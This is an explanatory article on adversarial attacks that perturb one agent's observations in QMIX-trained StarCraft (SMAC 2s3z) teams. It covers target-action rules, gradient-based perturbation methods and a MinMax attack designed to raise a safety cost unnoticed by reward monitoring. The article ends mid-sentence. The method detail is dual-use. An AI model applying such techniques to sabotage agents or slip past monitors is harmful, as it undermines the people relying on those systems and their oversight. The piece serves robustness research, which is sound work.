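# Attacks that perturb one agent's observations in cooperative StarCraft teams

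## StarCraft battles, QMIX teams and the attack in outline

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several software agents, by trial and error, to earn a shared reward. Engineers have tried it on traffic lights, self-driving cars and mobile phone base stations, where each controller acts on partial information and only the joint outcome counts. An observation attack alters the numbers that reach one agent, without interfering with training, so that the agent acts on a false picture of its surroundings while its teammates carry on as before. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe their work as the first to study cooperative learning teams under attack. They tested their attack in a small battle from the computer game StarCraft II.

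### A battle on the 2s3z map

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) presents SMAC, a benchmark of short StarCraft II battles between two armies that are already on the field. It leaves out the rest of the full game, in which players gather resources, put up buildings and raise armies. Each allied unit has its own agent, which controls only that unit. The game's built-in AI controls the enemy army with a hand-written script that orders its units to attack at the start. A battle ends when one side has no units left or when a time limit runs out. Running out of time counts as a defeat for the agents, so a team cannot avoid losing by keeping its last unit out of reach.

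Lin and colleagues used the 2s3z map, on which each side has two Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three Zealots, which have to close in to strike. The scenario list in D4MARL's *StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC)* gives the map a limit of 120 steps, where a step is one round of decisions by all the agents. In *SMAClite*, an open-source imitation of the benchmark by Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), each step takes half a second of game time, so 120 steps would take about a minute.

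An idle StarCraft unit normally shoots back when an enemy attacks it. Samvelyan and colleagues turned this behavior off for the allied units but left it on for the enemy, because they wanted all of the team's tactics to come from the agents. This matters for the observation attack because an allied unit whose agent picks bad actions won't automatically defend itself.

Good play on these maps consists of what StarCraft players call micromanagement. The basic technique is focus fire, in which several units shoot the same enemy until it dies and then move on to the next, ideally without firing more shots than they need to kill it. A crude script that repeatedly sends the whole team to attack the nearest enemy wins 90% of battles on 2s3z, according to Samvelyan and colleagues. QMIX, the training method that Lin and colleagues attacked, reached 99% there. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained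 their own QMIX teams in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* and got 97.6%.

*MA-JEPA* (2026), a paper on learned simulators for agent teams, still includes 2s3z among its eight SMAC test maps and labels it "Easy". An easy map is useful for studying attacks because the team almost never loses on its own, so nearly every defeat can be attributed to the attacker. But Ellis, Moalla and colleagues (2022) found that on many SMAC maps a policy (the rule that turns observations into actions) can win a non-trivial share of battles with the step number as its only input, because the armies and starting positions on each map are the same every time. Teams trained under such conditions may have had little practice at coping with a teammate that behaves strangely, so results from 2s3z could overstate how fragile cooperative teams are in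 general. Ellis and colleagues built a successor, SMACv2, that randomizes the armies and their starting positions.

### What an agent observes and what it can do

An agent in SMAC receives a list of numbers rather than an image. For every other unit within a sight range of 9, friend or enemy, the list gives its distance, its position relative to the agent's own unit, its health, its shield and its type. Damage depletes a unit's shield before its health, and the shield regenerates if the unit avoids damage for a while. SMAC divides every number by its maximum, so full health is 1 and half health is 0.5.

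Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* that all of a unit's numbers in the list drop to zero when it dies or leaves the agent's sight range. The agent therefore cannot distinguish a dead teammate from one out of range.

Michalski and colleagues give the order of the list, and from it one can count the entries for 2s3z:

| Part of the observation | Numbers per unit | Units | Total |
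|---|---|---|---|
| Which of the four directions are open | – | – | 4 |
| Enemies: in range or not, distance, two coordinates, health, shield, type (two numbers) | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| Teammates: visible or not, then the same seven numbers | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| Own unit: health, shield, type (two numbers) | 4 | 1 | 4 |

That makes 80, the figure Lee and colleagues report for this map. Lin and colleagues report 96 input features, probably because a QMIX agent's network also takes in the agent's last action, which needs 11 numbers on this map, and a label for which of the five agents it is, which needs 5. If so, 16 of the inputs do not describe the battlefield. Lin and colleagues give the range of the features as −1 to 1, while Michalski and colleagues give it as 0 to 1. The wider range seems correct, because a relative coordinate has to be able to go negative to separate an enemy on the left from one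 on the right.

An agent can move its unit north, south, east or west, stop, or attack one particular enemy. Only dead units can take the "no-op" action, which does nothing. Lee and colleagues count six actions plus one per enemy, which makes 11 on 2s3z. A living unit can take at most ten of them.

An agent often has fewer actions to choose from. It can attack an enemy only within a shooting range of 6, less than its sight range of 9, so units must walk towards the enemy before they can fire. At each step SMAC supplies a mask, a list that marks every action as available or unavailable. Michalski and colleagues note that SMAC raises an error and stops running if an agent submits an unavailable action. The attacker is therefore limited to available actions too, and can only make a unit with no enemy in range walk the wrong way or stand still.

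### The reward

After every step the whole team receives one number. Samvelyan and colleagues set it equal to the damage the team has just done, plus 10 for each enemy killed and 200 for winning the battle, and then scaled the total so that a perfect battle earns about 20. With the scaling as Michalski and colleagues describe it, the reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t = \frac{20}{H + 10n + 200}\,\bigl(D_t + 10K_t + 200W_t\bigr),$$

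where $D_t$ is the health and shield that the enemy army lost in that step, $K_t$ the number of enemies killed, and $W_t$ is 1 if the battle was won at that step and 0 otherwise. $H$ is the health and shield of all enemies at the start, and $n$ is their number.

Suppose the five enemies have 750 points in total, which makes the denominator 1,000. Each point of damage then earns 0.02, each kill 0.2 and the win 4, so a complete victory earns 15 + 1 + 4 = 20. A team that does 450 points of damage and kills two enemies before it dies earns 9 + 0.4 = 9.4. A team can therefore earn nearly half the maximum reward with a win rate (the share of battles won) of zero. The formula has no term for the team's own losses, so a dead teammate lowers the reward only through the damage it no longer does. Because shields grow back, a team can remove the same points twice, which sometimes lifts the total slightly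 above 20.

### How QMIX trains a team

A shared reward complicates training because it is the same whichever agents did the useful work. Training each agent separately, with its teammates treated as part of the environment, gave a median win rate of only 75% on 2s3z in tests by Samvelyan and colleagues.

QMIX handles this by centralized training with decentralized execution. Training takes place in a simulator, where the algorithm has access to the full state of the battlefield and every agent's observations and actions. In an actual battle, each agent has only its own observations and past actions. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) gives the full account of the method, which has two main parts.

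The first is a network for each agent. At every step it takes in the agent's current observation and last action and outputs a Q-value for each action, which is an estimate of the future reward from taking that action now, with later rewards counting slightly less. Strictly, a single agent's Q-value in QMIX is only a score for ranking its actions, since the reward belongs to the team, but the literature uses the same word for both. The network is recurrent, so it carries a memory from one step to the next, and a past observation can still affect a later choice. On SMAC all agents usually share one set of weights, and the label in the input lets them behave differently.

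The second part, the mixing network, combines the Q-values of the agents' chosen actions into one value for the team, $Q_{tot}$. Training adjusts all the networks together to bring $Q_{tot}$ at one step closer to the reward just received plus the best $Q_{tot}$ available at the next step. The agents' networks learn through the mixing network, which in effect divides credit for the team's reward among the agents.

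Rashid and colleagues put one restriction on the mixing. For every agent $a$,

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_a} \ge 0.$$

QMIX allows only non-negative weights in the mixing network to ensure that the team value never falls when one agent's value rises. Other networks compute these weights from the current state of the battlefield, so an agent's value can count heavily in one situation and hardly at all in another.

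A small example shows the benefit of the restriction. Two agents each choose between actions A and B. The team values below come from a game that Rashid and colleagues use, and the individual values are one simple choice that fits the team values.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | $Q_1$ | $Q_2$ | $Q_{tot}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | B | 1 | 1 | 8 |

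Agent 1 compares its own two numbers, 0 and 1, and takes B. Agent 2 does the same. Together they reach the best row without looking at each other's values or at the last column. The same would happen with other numbers. From any row, switching agent 1 to its highest-valued action raises $Q_1$ or leaves it unchanged, so $Q_{tot}$ cannot go down. Switching agent 2 in the same way cannot lower $Q_{tot}$ either. The row where both agents take their own best action is therefore at least as good as every other row. The argument also holds for five agents with ten actions each, so the team does not have to search through 100,000 combinations.

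An older method adds the agents' values, which also satisfies the condition, but no sum can reproduce the jump from 1 to 8. When Rashid and colleagues trained such a sum on this game, it put the best row at 6.51. In a longer version, where the agents first chose between this game and a sure reward of 7, the team wrongly took the 7. QMIX learned the value of 8 and chose the game that offered it. However, the QMIX restriction rules out some situations. If the top row changes from 0 to 2, agent 1 does better with A if agent 2 plays A (2 against 1) but with B if agent 2 plays B (8 against 1). Its best action now depends on what its teammate does in the same step, and no mixing that obeys the condition can represent those values exactly, though QMIX still finds the best row in this case.

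The mixing network is used only during training. In battle, each of the five agents takes the available action with the highest Q-value in its own network. Nothing compares the agents' choices or checks whether their inputs are accurate.

### Adversarial examples

For any input to a neural network one can compute how fast the output changes as that input moves. These rates, taken together, are the gradient. Training uses gradients to adjust a network's weights. An attacker can leave the weights as they are and use gradients to adjust the input instead, looking for a small change that produces a wrong output. Such an altered input is an adversarial example. The simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method, moves every input number by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction does harm. Lee and colleagues write it, for a QMIX agent with observation $o$ and chosen action $a$,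 as

$$\tilde{o} = o - \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_{o}\, Q(a)\bigr), \qquad \epsilon = 0.1.$$

This lowers the value of the action the agent was going to take, and the agent takes whichever action then has the highest value. A targeted adversarial example has to meet a stricter condition, because it must produce one particular wrong output. Against a QMIX agent, the altered observation must give one chosen action, the target action, the highest Q-value. Suppose an agent's network gives 3.0 to attacking and 2.8 to walking west, and that raising some input lowers the first value and raises the second, each at a rate of 1. Raising that input by 0.15 changes the values to 2.85 and 2.95, so the unit walks west. Real networks have many inputs and respond nonlinearly, so the attacker usually searches in small steps, recomputing the gradient at each one.

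### The attack in outline

The attacker in Lin and colleagues' study chooses one victim before the battle and keeps it throughout. On 2s3z, the victim was one of the two Stalkers. The attacker cannot give the Stalker orders or tamper with the other four units, which keep using the policies they learned in training. It can only change the victim's observation at each step, by as little as possible, to minimize the total team reward. Lin and colleagues argue that this set-up is realistic because someone who breaks into a distributed system may well gain control of only one node. Their results are therefore about a misled Stalker, and a Zealot might matter more or less to its team.

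At every step of the battle, before the victim acts, the attack picks a target action that would hurt the team if the victim took it. Several rules can make this choice, and the most damaging are policies that Lin and colleagues trained for this purpose by reinforcement learning. The attack then searches for a targeted adversarial example, using gradients from the victim's own network and a method they call d-JSMA, until that network ranks the target action first or the search fails.

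The attack chooses the victim's wrong action before perturbing its observation because an attacker who only pushes the victim away from its preferred action doesn't control what it does instead, and a wrong action does not always harm the team much. Lin and colleagues found that the plain fast gradient sign method did less harm to the team than having the victim act at random.

With both steps together, the team's win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%, and its average reward from 20 to 9.4.

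## Choosing a harmful action for one agent

Many of the mistakes an agent can make do little harm to its team. A Stalker that shoots the wrong enemy still does damage and earns the team reward. One that steps north when it should have gone south can step back half a second later. Lin and colleagues count this among the difficulties of attacking a cooperative team, because an attack that causes many wrong actions succeeds only if those actions lower the reward over the rest of the battle.

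The team still won 28.7% of its battles under the plain fast gradient sign method, which only pushes the victim off its preferred action, compared with 3.4% when the victim acted at random. This is probably because the victim usually switches to the action its network ranks second, which is nearly as good. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) argue more generally, in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, that pushing agents towards arbitrary or locally bad actions does not ensure that the team fails.

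Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, call an attack "myopic" if it picks the worst action at each step without planning ahead. A stronger attacker may choose a sequence of actions that each look mild but together lead the agent into a trap.

### Why QMIX's team value is a poor guide

An attacker who has a copy of the mixing network seems to own a ready-made measure of harm. He could try each of the victim's actions, read off the team value $Q_{tot}$ and take the lowest. But Lin and colleagues warn that this number is inaccurate when an agent misbehaves, and the reason lies in how QMIX learns it. Rashid and colleagues train $Q_{tot}$ towards the target

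$$y = r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{u}'} Q_{tot}(s', \mathbf{u}'),$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $\gamma$ is a discount factor a little below 1, $s'$ is the next state and $\mathbf{u}'$ ranges over all combinations of the agents' next actions. Because of the maximum, the estimate for any action, however bad, assumes that all five agents play as well as they can from the next step on. $Q_{tot}$ is thus the price of a single slip. The attacker will mislead the victim again at the next step, so he needs the price of a slip followed by many more.

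The two measures of harm can rank actions differently. Suppose a Stalker's weapon is reloading. Stepping back loses the team 0.1 points if the Stalker steps forward again at once, while staying put and then firing at the wrong enemy loses 0.3 because it delays a kill. By the team value, firing at the wrong enemy is the worse mistake. But stepping back can be worse if the Stalker repeats the mistake every time, because it is soon out of range for good, which might lose the team 6 points. A Stalker that always fires at the wrong enemy still does damage.

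The training data add to the error. Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) note in *Weighted QMIX* that, in practice, QMIX weights its fit to each combination of actions by how often the agents took it. The agents sometimes act at random to explore, but each does so independently. Battles in which four units play well while the fifth sabotages them for a hundred steps must be very rare in training, so QMIX's values for them are largely extrapolated.

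The restriction on the mixing network also causes errors. *Weighted QMIX* describes a game in which two agents earn 1 if they choose the same action and 0 if they don't. No mixing that obeys the restriction can represent this game. One of the two best fits assigns 1 to the pair in which both agents play B, and 1/3 to each of the other three pairs. If one agent switches from B to A, the estimate falls to 1/3 while the true value falls to 0. If the other agent then switches to A too, the estimate stays at 1/3 while the true value returns to 1. Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues proved that whenever QMIX identifies the best combination, it also gives that combination's exact value. The errors are then all in the values of the other combinations, which are the ones an attacker wants to compare.

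An attacker also can't solve this problem by following gradients from the victim's observation to the team's reward. Lin and colleagues point out that estimating that reward involves non-differentiable operations, such as taking a maximum.

### Random, local worst and QMIX worst

Lin and colleagues compared five rules for choosing the target action, and three of them need no training. The random rule picks any available action with equal probability. The local worst rule (LW) picks the available action with the lowest Q-value in the victim's own network,

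$$a^{LW} = \arg\min_{a} Q_v(o, a),$$

where $o$ is the victim's observation. The QMIX worst rule runs each of the victim's Q-values through the mixing network in turn and picks the action that gives the lowest $Q_{tot}$.

Local worst and QMIX worst should choose the same action almost all the time. In QMIX, the team value never falls when one agent's value rises, so if the teammates' actions stay the same, the victim's lowest-valued action must give the lowest team value or tie for it. A tie can arise when the mixing network gives the victim's value no weight. The attacker therefore gains essentially nothing from the copy of the mixing network and the full battlefield state that QMIX worst also requires.

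Later work still uses both versions. In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) choose the action that minimizes the team value and describe earlier work that minimizes the agent's own value. On a team trained with QMIX, both versions should choose the same action.

Both rules share the flaws of the values they use. They are myopic in Sun and colleagues' sense, and they rely on the bottom of the action ranking. Training had little need to make that part of the ranking accurate, because an agent only has to know which action comes first to play well.

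### Optimized worst: the victim's part as a single-agent problem

Lin and colleagues wanted to know how much damage one agent can do at worst, so they trained a policy to do it. The optimized worst rule (OW) starts from the ordinary objective of team training, which is to choose the parameters $\theta^1, \dots, \theta^N$ of all $N$ agents so as to maximize the discounted team reward:

$$\max_{\theta^1,\dots,\theta^N} \; \sum_{t} \gamma^t R_t(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t, s_{t+1}).$$

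Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $\mathbf{a}_t$ contains the actions of all the agents, and $R_t$ is the team reward. The attacker now freezes the four teammates. Each keeps its trained network and always takes its highest-valued action, so what it does follows entirely from what it has observed. Write $\pi^{-v}(s)$ for the four actions the teammates take in state $s$. (Their networks have memory, so strictly $s$ has to include what those memories hold.) The probability of the next state then depends on nothing but the current state and the victim's action $a^v$:

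$$P_v(s' \mid s, a^v) = P\bigl(s' \mid s,\, a^v,\, \pi^{-v}(s)\bigr).$$

The same substitution works for the reward. From the victim's position the teammates have become part of the environment, like the scripted enemy army, and what remains is an ordinary problem with one learner. Its objective is

$$\min_{\theta'^v} \; \sum_{t} \gamma^t R_t(s_t, a^v_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where $\theta'^v$ are the parameters of the new, harmful policy. Freezing fixes the teammates' networks and leaves their behavior free to vary. If the victim runs away, they still respond to its absence in whatever way they learned to.

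To solve this problem, Lin and colleagues used a deep Q-network (DQN), the single-agent method that QMIX extends. The attacker's network receives the victim's observation and outputs a value for each action. During training, it controls the victim through many battles and learns from the rewards that follow. A DQN maximizes reward, so the attacker must train it on $-R_t$, the team's reward with the sign reversed. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes this minus sign explicitly in a later attack that also chooses the victim.

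This procedure avoids the main faults of the team value. The DQN's target also contains a maximum over next actions, but these are now the attacker's own, so the estimate assumes continued sabotage instead of a return to good play. The DQN trains on battles full of situations that were rare in QMIX's training. The attacker needs no mixing network, because he measures the team's reward instead of predicting it from the agents' values.

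Researchers who attack single agents had been developing similar methods. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) treats a fixed agent and its environment as one decision problem whose best policy is the strongest possible attacker. The attacker's action is the altered observation itself, so attacking a 2s3z agent would mean choosing 96 numbers at every step. Sun and colleagues split the task as Lin and colleagues do, with a learner that proposes how the agent's behavior should change and a separate procedure that finds an observation to cause that change. They argue that this usually makes the learner's problem much smaller. In the Atari games they studied, an agent has at most 18 actions, while its observation is a whole image.

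SMAC's reward ignores the team's own losses, so OW is not directly rewarded for getting its teammates killed. Li and colleagues, by contrast, rewarded their StarCraft attacker for both the team's losses and the enemy's survival. Despite its name, the "optimized worst" policy may not be the worst possible, because a DQN finds an approximate solution and this one has only the victim's partial view of the battle. The damage it does, measured by reward, is therefore a lower bound on what one agent can do.

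### OWR: harmful actions that are easier to induce

OW chooses as if the attacker could simply give the victim orders. In the actual attack, though, Lin and colleagues saw the search for a suitable observation fail at times when the target's Q-value lay too far below that of the original action. They also argued that the victim need not take the most harmful action at every step, so long as it does so at the steps that matter most. Their fifth rule, regularized optimized worst (OWR), adds a penalty for targets that look hard to induce. The loss for the attacker's network is

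$$L = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl[\bigl(y_t^b - Q_{att}(o_t^b, a_t^b)\bigr)^2 + \lambda\, d_{diff}^2\Bigr], \qquad y_t^b = r_t^b + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{att}(o_{t+1}^b, a').$$

$Q_{att}$ is the attacker's network, $b$ indexes the $B$ samples in a training batch, and $T$ is the number of steps. The squared difference on the left is the usual DQN loss. In the penalty, $d_{diff}$ is the gap in Q-value between the target action and the victim's original best action, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on that gap.

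The formula needs care in two places. First, Lin and colleagues call $r_t$ the reward for the step. If that meant the team's reward $R_t$, training would produce a victim that helps its team win, so $r_t$ has to mean $-R_t$. The second difficulty is how the penalty takes effect. If $d_{diff}$ comes from the victim's frozen network and the target is one of a few discrete actions, a small change in the attacker's weights doesn't change $d_{diff}$, so the penalty has no effect on gradient descent on $L$. The penalty has to influence which action the attacker values most. The simplest way is to subtract it from the attacker's reward, as the example below does.

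In this example with invented numbers, the victim has five available actions and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The harm column shows how much the attacker expects each action to reduce the team's reward, compared with leaving the victim alone at this step.

| Action | Victim's Q-value | Gap $d$ | Harm | Harm − 0.5 $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack enemy 1 (preferred) | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack enemy 2 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.295 |
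| Stop | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.82 |
| Walk west | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.50 |
| Walk north | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.5 | −0.92 |

Local worst picks walking north, which has the lowest Q-value. OW picks walking west, which does the most harm. OWR picks stopping, which does four fifths as much harm as walking west and has less than a third of the gap. The average harm would be 1.8 for OWR and 1.25 for OW if the search for a changed observation succeeded 90% of the time for stopping and 50% of the time for walking west, and a failed search did no harm.

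The weight $\lambda$ needs some tuning. Below about 0.14, OWR makes the same choice as OW here. Above about 4.9, it chooses the action of attacking enemy 2, which is very easy to induce but nearly harmless. With a sensible value in between, the policy accepts a large gap only at steps where a lot of reward is at stake.

The gap is also only a rough measure of difficulty, which depends on how far the inputs have to move. If changing one input moves two Q-values towards each other at a combined rate of 10, a change of 0.2 closes a gap of 2, but at a rate of 1, even a gap of 0.6 takes a change of 0.6. Other methods avoid the proxy by including the search in the training. In Sun and colleagues' method, the learner proposes a change in behavior, a fixed procedure perturbs the observation as far as its budget allows, and the learner receives the resulting reward. Chen and colleagues do the same.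 A target that the search can't reach then brings little reward, so the learner drops it without any penalty term. However, the search has to run at every step of the training.

### What the five rules do when the attacker controls the victim

To compare the rules, Lin and colleagues used each one to choose the victim's actions directly for 500 games, without perturbing its observations.

| Rule for the victim's actions | Win rate | Average team reward | Reward lost |
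|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.80% | 20.00 | – |
| Random | 3.40% | 11.10 | 8.90 |
| QMIX worst | 1.41% | 10.58 | 9.42 |
| Local worst | 1.00% | 10.52 | 9.48 |
| OW | 0% | 9.39 | 10.61 |
| OWR | 0% | 9.35 | 10.65 |

Random actions alone remove 96.4 of the 99.8 percentage points of win rate, which leaves at most 3.4 for any cleverer rule to remove. A Stalker acting at random would still attack half the time when all five enemies are in range, since five of its ten available actions are attacks, but the team evidently needs more than that from its second Stalker.

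Training a policy therefore adds little on this map if the measure is battles won. The team won 5 of 500 games under Local worst, which needs no training, and none under OW. This difference could be luck, because if the two rules were equally strong, all five wins would fall under one rule, whichever it was, about once in 16 comparisons. Winning under OW may also still be possible, since zero wins is consistent with a true win rate of up to about 0.6%.

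The average reward separates the rules better because it doesn't hit a floor at zero. Random actions lower the team's reward by 8.90 points, local worst by 9.48 and OWR by 10.65. Random actions therefore achieve about five sixths of the largest loss, and OWR's learning adds 1.17 points to the loss from local worst. That addition matters if the attacker cares how much damage the enemy army suffers, but not if he only wants the team to lose.

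The remaining differences are too small to conclude much from. Local worst and QMIX worst differ by 0.06 points, which is expected because they nearly always pick the same action. When the attacker controls the victim directly, no action is hard to induce, so OWR's penalty can only weaken the attack, yet OWR is 0.04 points ahead of OW. Lin and colleagues report averages without any measure of spread, and the most likely explanation is chance in training or in the test games.

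The choice of target action can still matter despite these results. On a map where the team can spare a unit, the difference in harm between a victim that acts randomly and one that acts maliciously would be larger. All five rules are also stronger than merely pushing the victim off its preferred action, which left the team with more than a quarter of its wins.

### Allowing for teammates that compensate

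Teammates can reduce the harm from a bad action. Lee, Hwang and colleagues describe units that heal an attacked teammate or move to guard it. OW learns about these reactions only through experience. If the frozen teammates make up for some kind of mistake in the training battles, that mistake lowers the reward only slightly, and the policy learns to prefer other mistakes.

The MinMax attack, which Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) describe in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead calculates the compensation at each step. The teams in that study learn to earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost, a running total of dangerous behavior, below a limit. The attacker tries to raise the safety cost without lowering the reward, so that anyone who monitors only the reward notices nothing.

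The attack chooses target actions $a_{\mathcal M}$ for the misled agents by solving

$$\max_{a_{\mathcal M}} \; \min_{\nu} \; Q\bigl(s,\, a_{\mathcal M},\, \{a^j + \nu^j\}\bigr), \qquad \lVert \nu^j \rVert \le \alpha \sigma^j.$$

In the version that aims directly at safety, $Q$ is a network's estimate of the future safety cost. The action that unattacked teammate $j$ would normally take is $a^j$, and $\nu^j$ is its correction to that action, which the attack limits to a small multiple $\alpha$ of the usual variation $\sigma^j$ in that teammate's actions. The inner minimum finds the corrections that would reduce the safety cost most, and the outer maximum finds the target actions that do the most harm despite those corrections. Suppose one target action would lead to a safety cost of 10 if the teammates didn't correct their actions but only 3 if they did, while a second would lead to 7 without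 corrections and 6 with them. An attacker who ignores the teammates' corrections would choose the first target and might get only 3, while MinMax would choose the second and get at least 6.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on simulated walking robots, robot hands and road traffic. In a robot-hand task with six agents, one of the trained teams normally had a safety cost of 0. When three of the agents were misled, an attack that maximized the predicted cost without allowing for compensation raised the cost to 18.6, and MinMax raised it to 21.4. The reward stayed slightly above its normal level. MinMax's advantage is modest compared with the spread of the results, which was more than 9 points for each attack. With a differently trained team and one misled agent, random noise in the observations produced a higher cost (37.4) than this version of MinMax (35.3), although the noise also lowered the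 reward a little.

None of these tasks is a StarCraft battle, and SMAC has no safety cost for an attack to raise. MinMax also finds its target actions by following a gradient, which works for the force on a robot's joint but not for a choice among eleven discrete actions. Its estimate $Q$ comes from a network trained on the team's normal play, so it has the same weakness as QMIX's team value. Both measure the harm from one bad step, assuming that every agent behaves well afterwards.

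## Changing the observation so that the agent takes that action

To make the victim's network rank the target action first, Lin and colleagues had to modify two methods that other researchers had developed for image classifiers.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes a single step:

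$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J(x, y)\bigr).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is the correct class, and $J$ is the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce and the attack is meant to increase.

Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why such a small step can work. If an output is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, and the weights have an average size of $m$, then moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction changes the output by $\epsilon m n$. The total effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though each input still moves by only $\epsilon$.

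StarCraft agents are harder to attack this way because their observations are short. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked Atari agents that see four screens of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 inputs. An $\epsilon$ of 0.001 often cut their scores by half or more. A 2s3z agent has only 96 inputs, about 294 times fewer, so with weights of similar size the same $\epsilon$ would move its outputs about 294 times less. The real difference is probably smaller, because networks with more inputs tend to have smaller weights, but Lin and colleagues list the short observation as one of the difficulties of their problem.

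A game-playing agent has no correct class, so Huang and colleagues used the action that the agent was about to take, on the assumption that it plays well. They also had to work around the fact that a Q-network simply takes its top-ranked action. A tiny change in the input almost never changes which action comes first, so the gradient of that choice is zero nearly everywhere. They therefore converted the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function and used the usual classification loss:

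$$p_k = \frac{e^{Q_k}}{\sum_j e^{Q_j}}, \qquad J = -\log p_{a^*},$$

where $a^*$ is the preferred action. The gradient of this loss is

$$\nabla_x J = -(1 - p_{a^*})\,\nabla_x Q_{a^*} + \sum_{k \ne a^*} p_k \,\nabla_x Q_k.$$

A step along the gradient of this loss lowers the preferred action's value and raises each of the others with a weight equal to its probability. In the earlier OWR example, attacking enemy 2 (with a Q-value of 2.9) gets about eight times the weight of walking north (0.8). The method therefore favors the mistake that harms the team least. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues, 2017) made the same objection to this loss, that lowering the probability of the best action does not necessarily raise the probability of the worst.

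That bias is one likely reason why plain FGSM left the team with more wins (28.7%) than random actions did (3.4%). (In their text, Lin and colleagues call the 28.7% a team reward, but the reward tops out near 20, and they compare the figure with the 3.4% win rate.) The comparison also slightly favors the random rule, which controlled the victim's actions directly. FGSM has to change the victim's choice with a single gradient step, and whenever that step fails, the victim acts normally.

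### Following the target action's value

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) made two relevant changes to FGSM. They replaced the single step with many small ones, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping the result so that no input ended up more than $\epsilon$ from its original value. They also gave the attack a target, the class with the lowest predicted probability, because an untargeted attack on a classifier with many classes can produce uninteresting mistakes, such as taking one breed of sled dog for another. A Stalker that shoots enemy 2 instead of enemy 1 makes a similar mistake. With Q-values in place of class probabilities, the target becomes the action with the lowest Q-value, which is the target that local worst uses. Pattanaik and colleagues proposed the same target for reinforcement learning agents.

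Small steps help because a gradient is accurate only near the point where the attacker computed it. When Kurakin and colleagues attacked an image classifier, the one-step method halved its accuracy at the smallest $\epsilon$ they tried, 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, but did little further damage until $\epsilon$ passed 32. The targeted iterative method made the classifier fail on most images even at fairly small $\epsilon$. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes FGSM as designed for speed rather than for finding the smallest change that works.

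Lin and colleagues adapted the iterative method to Q-values and called the result it-FGSM. It replaces the gradient of the loss with the gradient of the target action's Q-value. With Kurakin and colleagues' clipping, one step is

$$X_{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{X,\epsilon}\Bigl\{X_n + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_X Q_t(X_n)\bigr)\Bigr\},$$

where $t$ is the target action and $\alpha$ is the step size. Its best result came with local worst targets, which brought the team's win rate down to 7.33% and its average reward to 11.63. That is a large improvement on plain FGSM, but a victim under direct control that acts at random still does more harm (3.4% and 11.10). With targets from the optimized worst policy (OW), it-FGSM did worse, because the search reached the target action less often.

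One likely weakness of it-FGSM is that it ignores every action except the target. Suppose two inputs have these effects on the victim's Q-values:

| Change to the observation | Target action | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|
| Raise own health by 0.1 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Raise an enemy's x coordinate by 0.1 | +0.02 | −0.03 |

it-FGSM raises both the health and the coordinate because each change raises the target's value. The target gains 0.11 and the preferred action gains 0.07, so the gap between them narrows by 0.04. Lowering the health while still raising the coordinate would narrow the gap by 0.06, because the preferred action's value would fall by 0.13 and the target's by only 0.07.

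The loss that Kurakin and colleagues used would have found the better option. Its gradient, for a target $t$, is

$$\nabla_x \log p_t = \nabla_x Q_t - \sum_k p_k \nabla_x Q_k,$$

which subtracts an average of all the actions' gradients from the target's own. Lin and colleagues dropped the subtraction when they switched to the bare Q-value. They did not compare the two versions, so it is unclear how much of it-FGSM's weakness comes from this choice and how much from the sign method itself.

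They also considered the stronger optimization attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* but decided against it because it would have needed a differentiable loss function that included the constraints on a StarCraft observation.

### Why changing one feature rarely works

An attacker can also change a few inputs a lot instead of changing every input a little. Huang and colleagues found that, for a fixed total amount of change, concentrating it on a few pixels lowered scores in Atari games the most. In Pong, the most harmful such change added a false ball below the real one.

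*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which chooses those few inputs systematically. The Jacobian is the table of gradients of every output with respect to every input. From this table the attack computes a saliency score for each input $i$, given the target output $t$:

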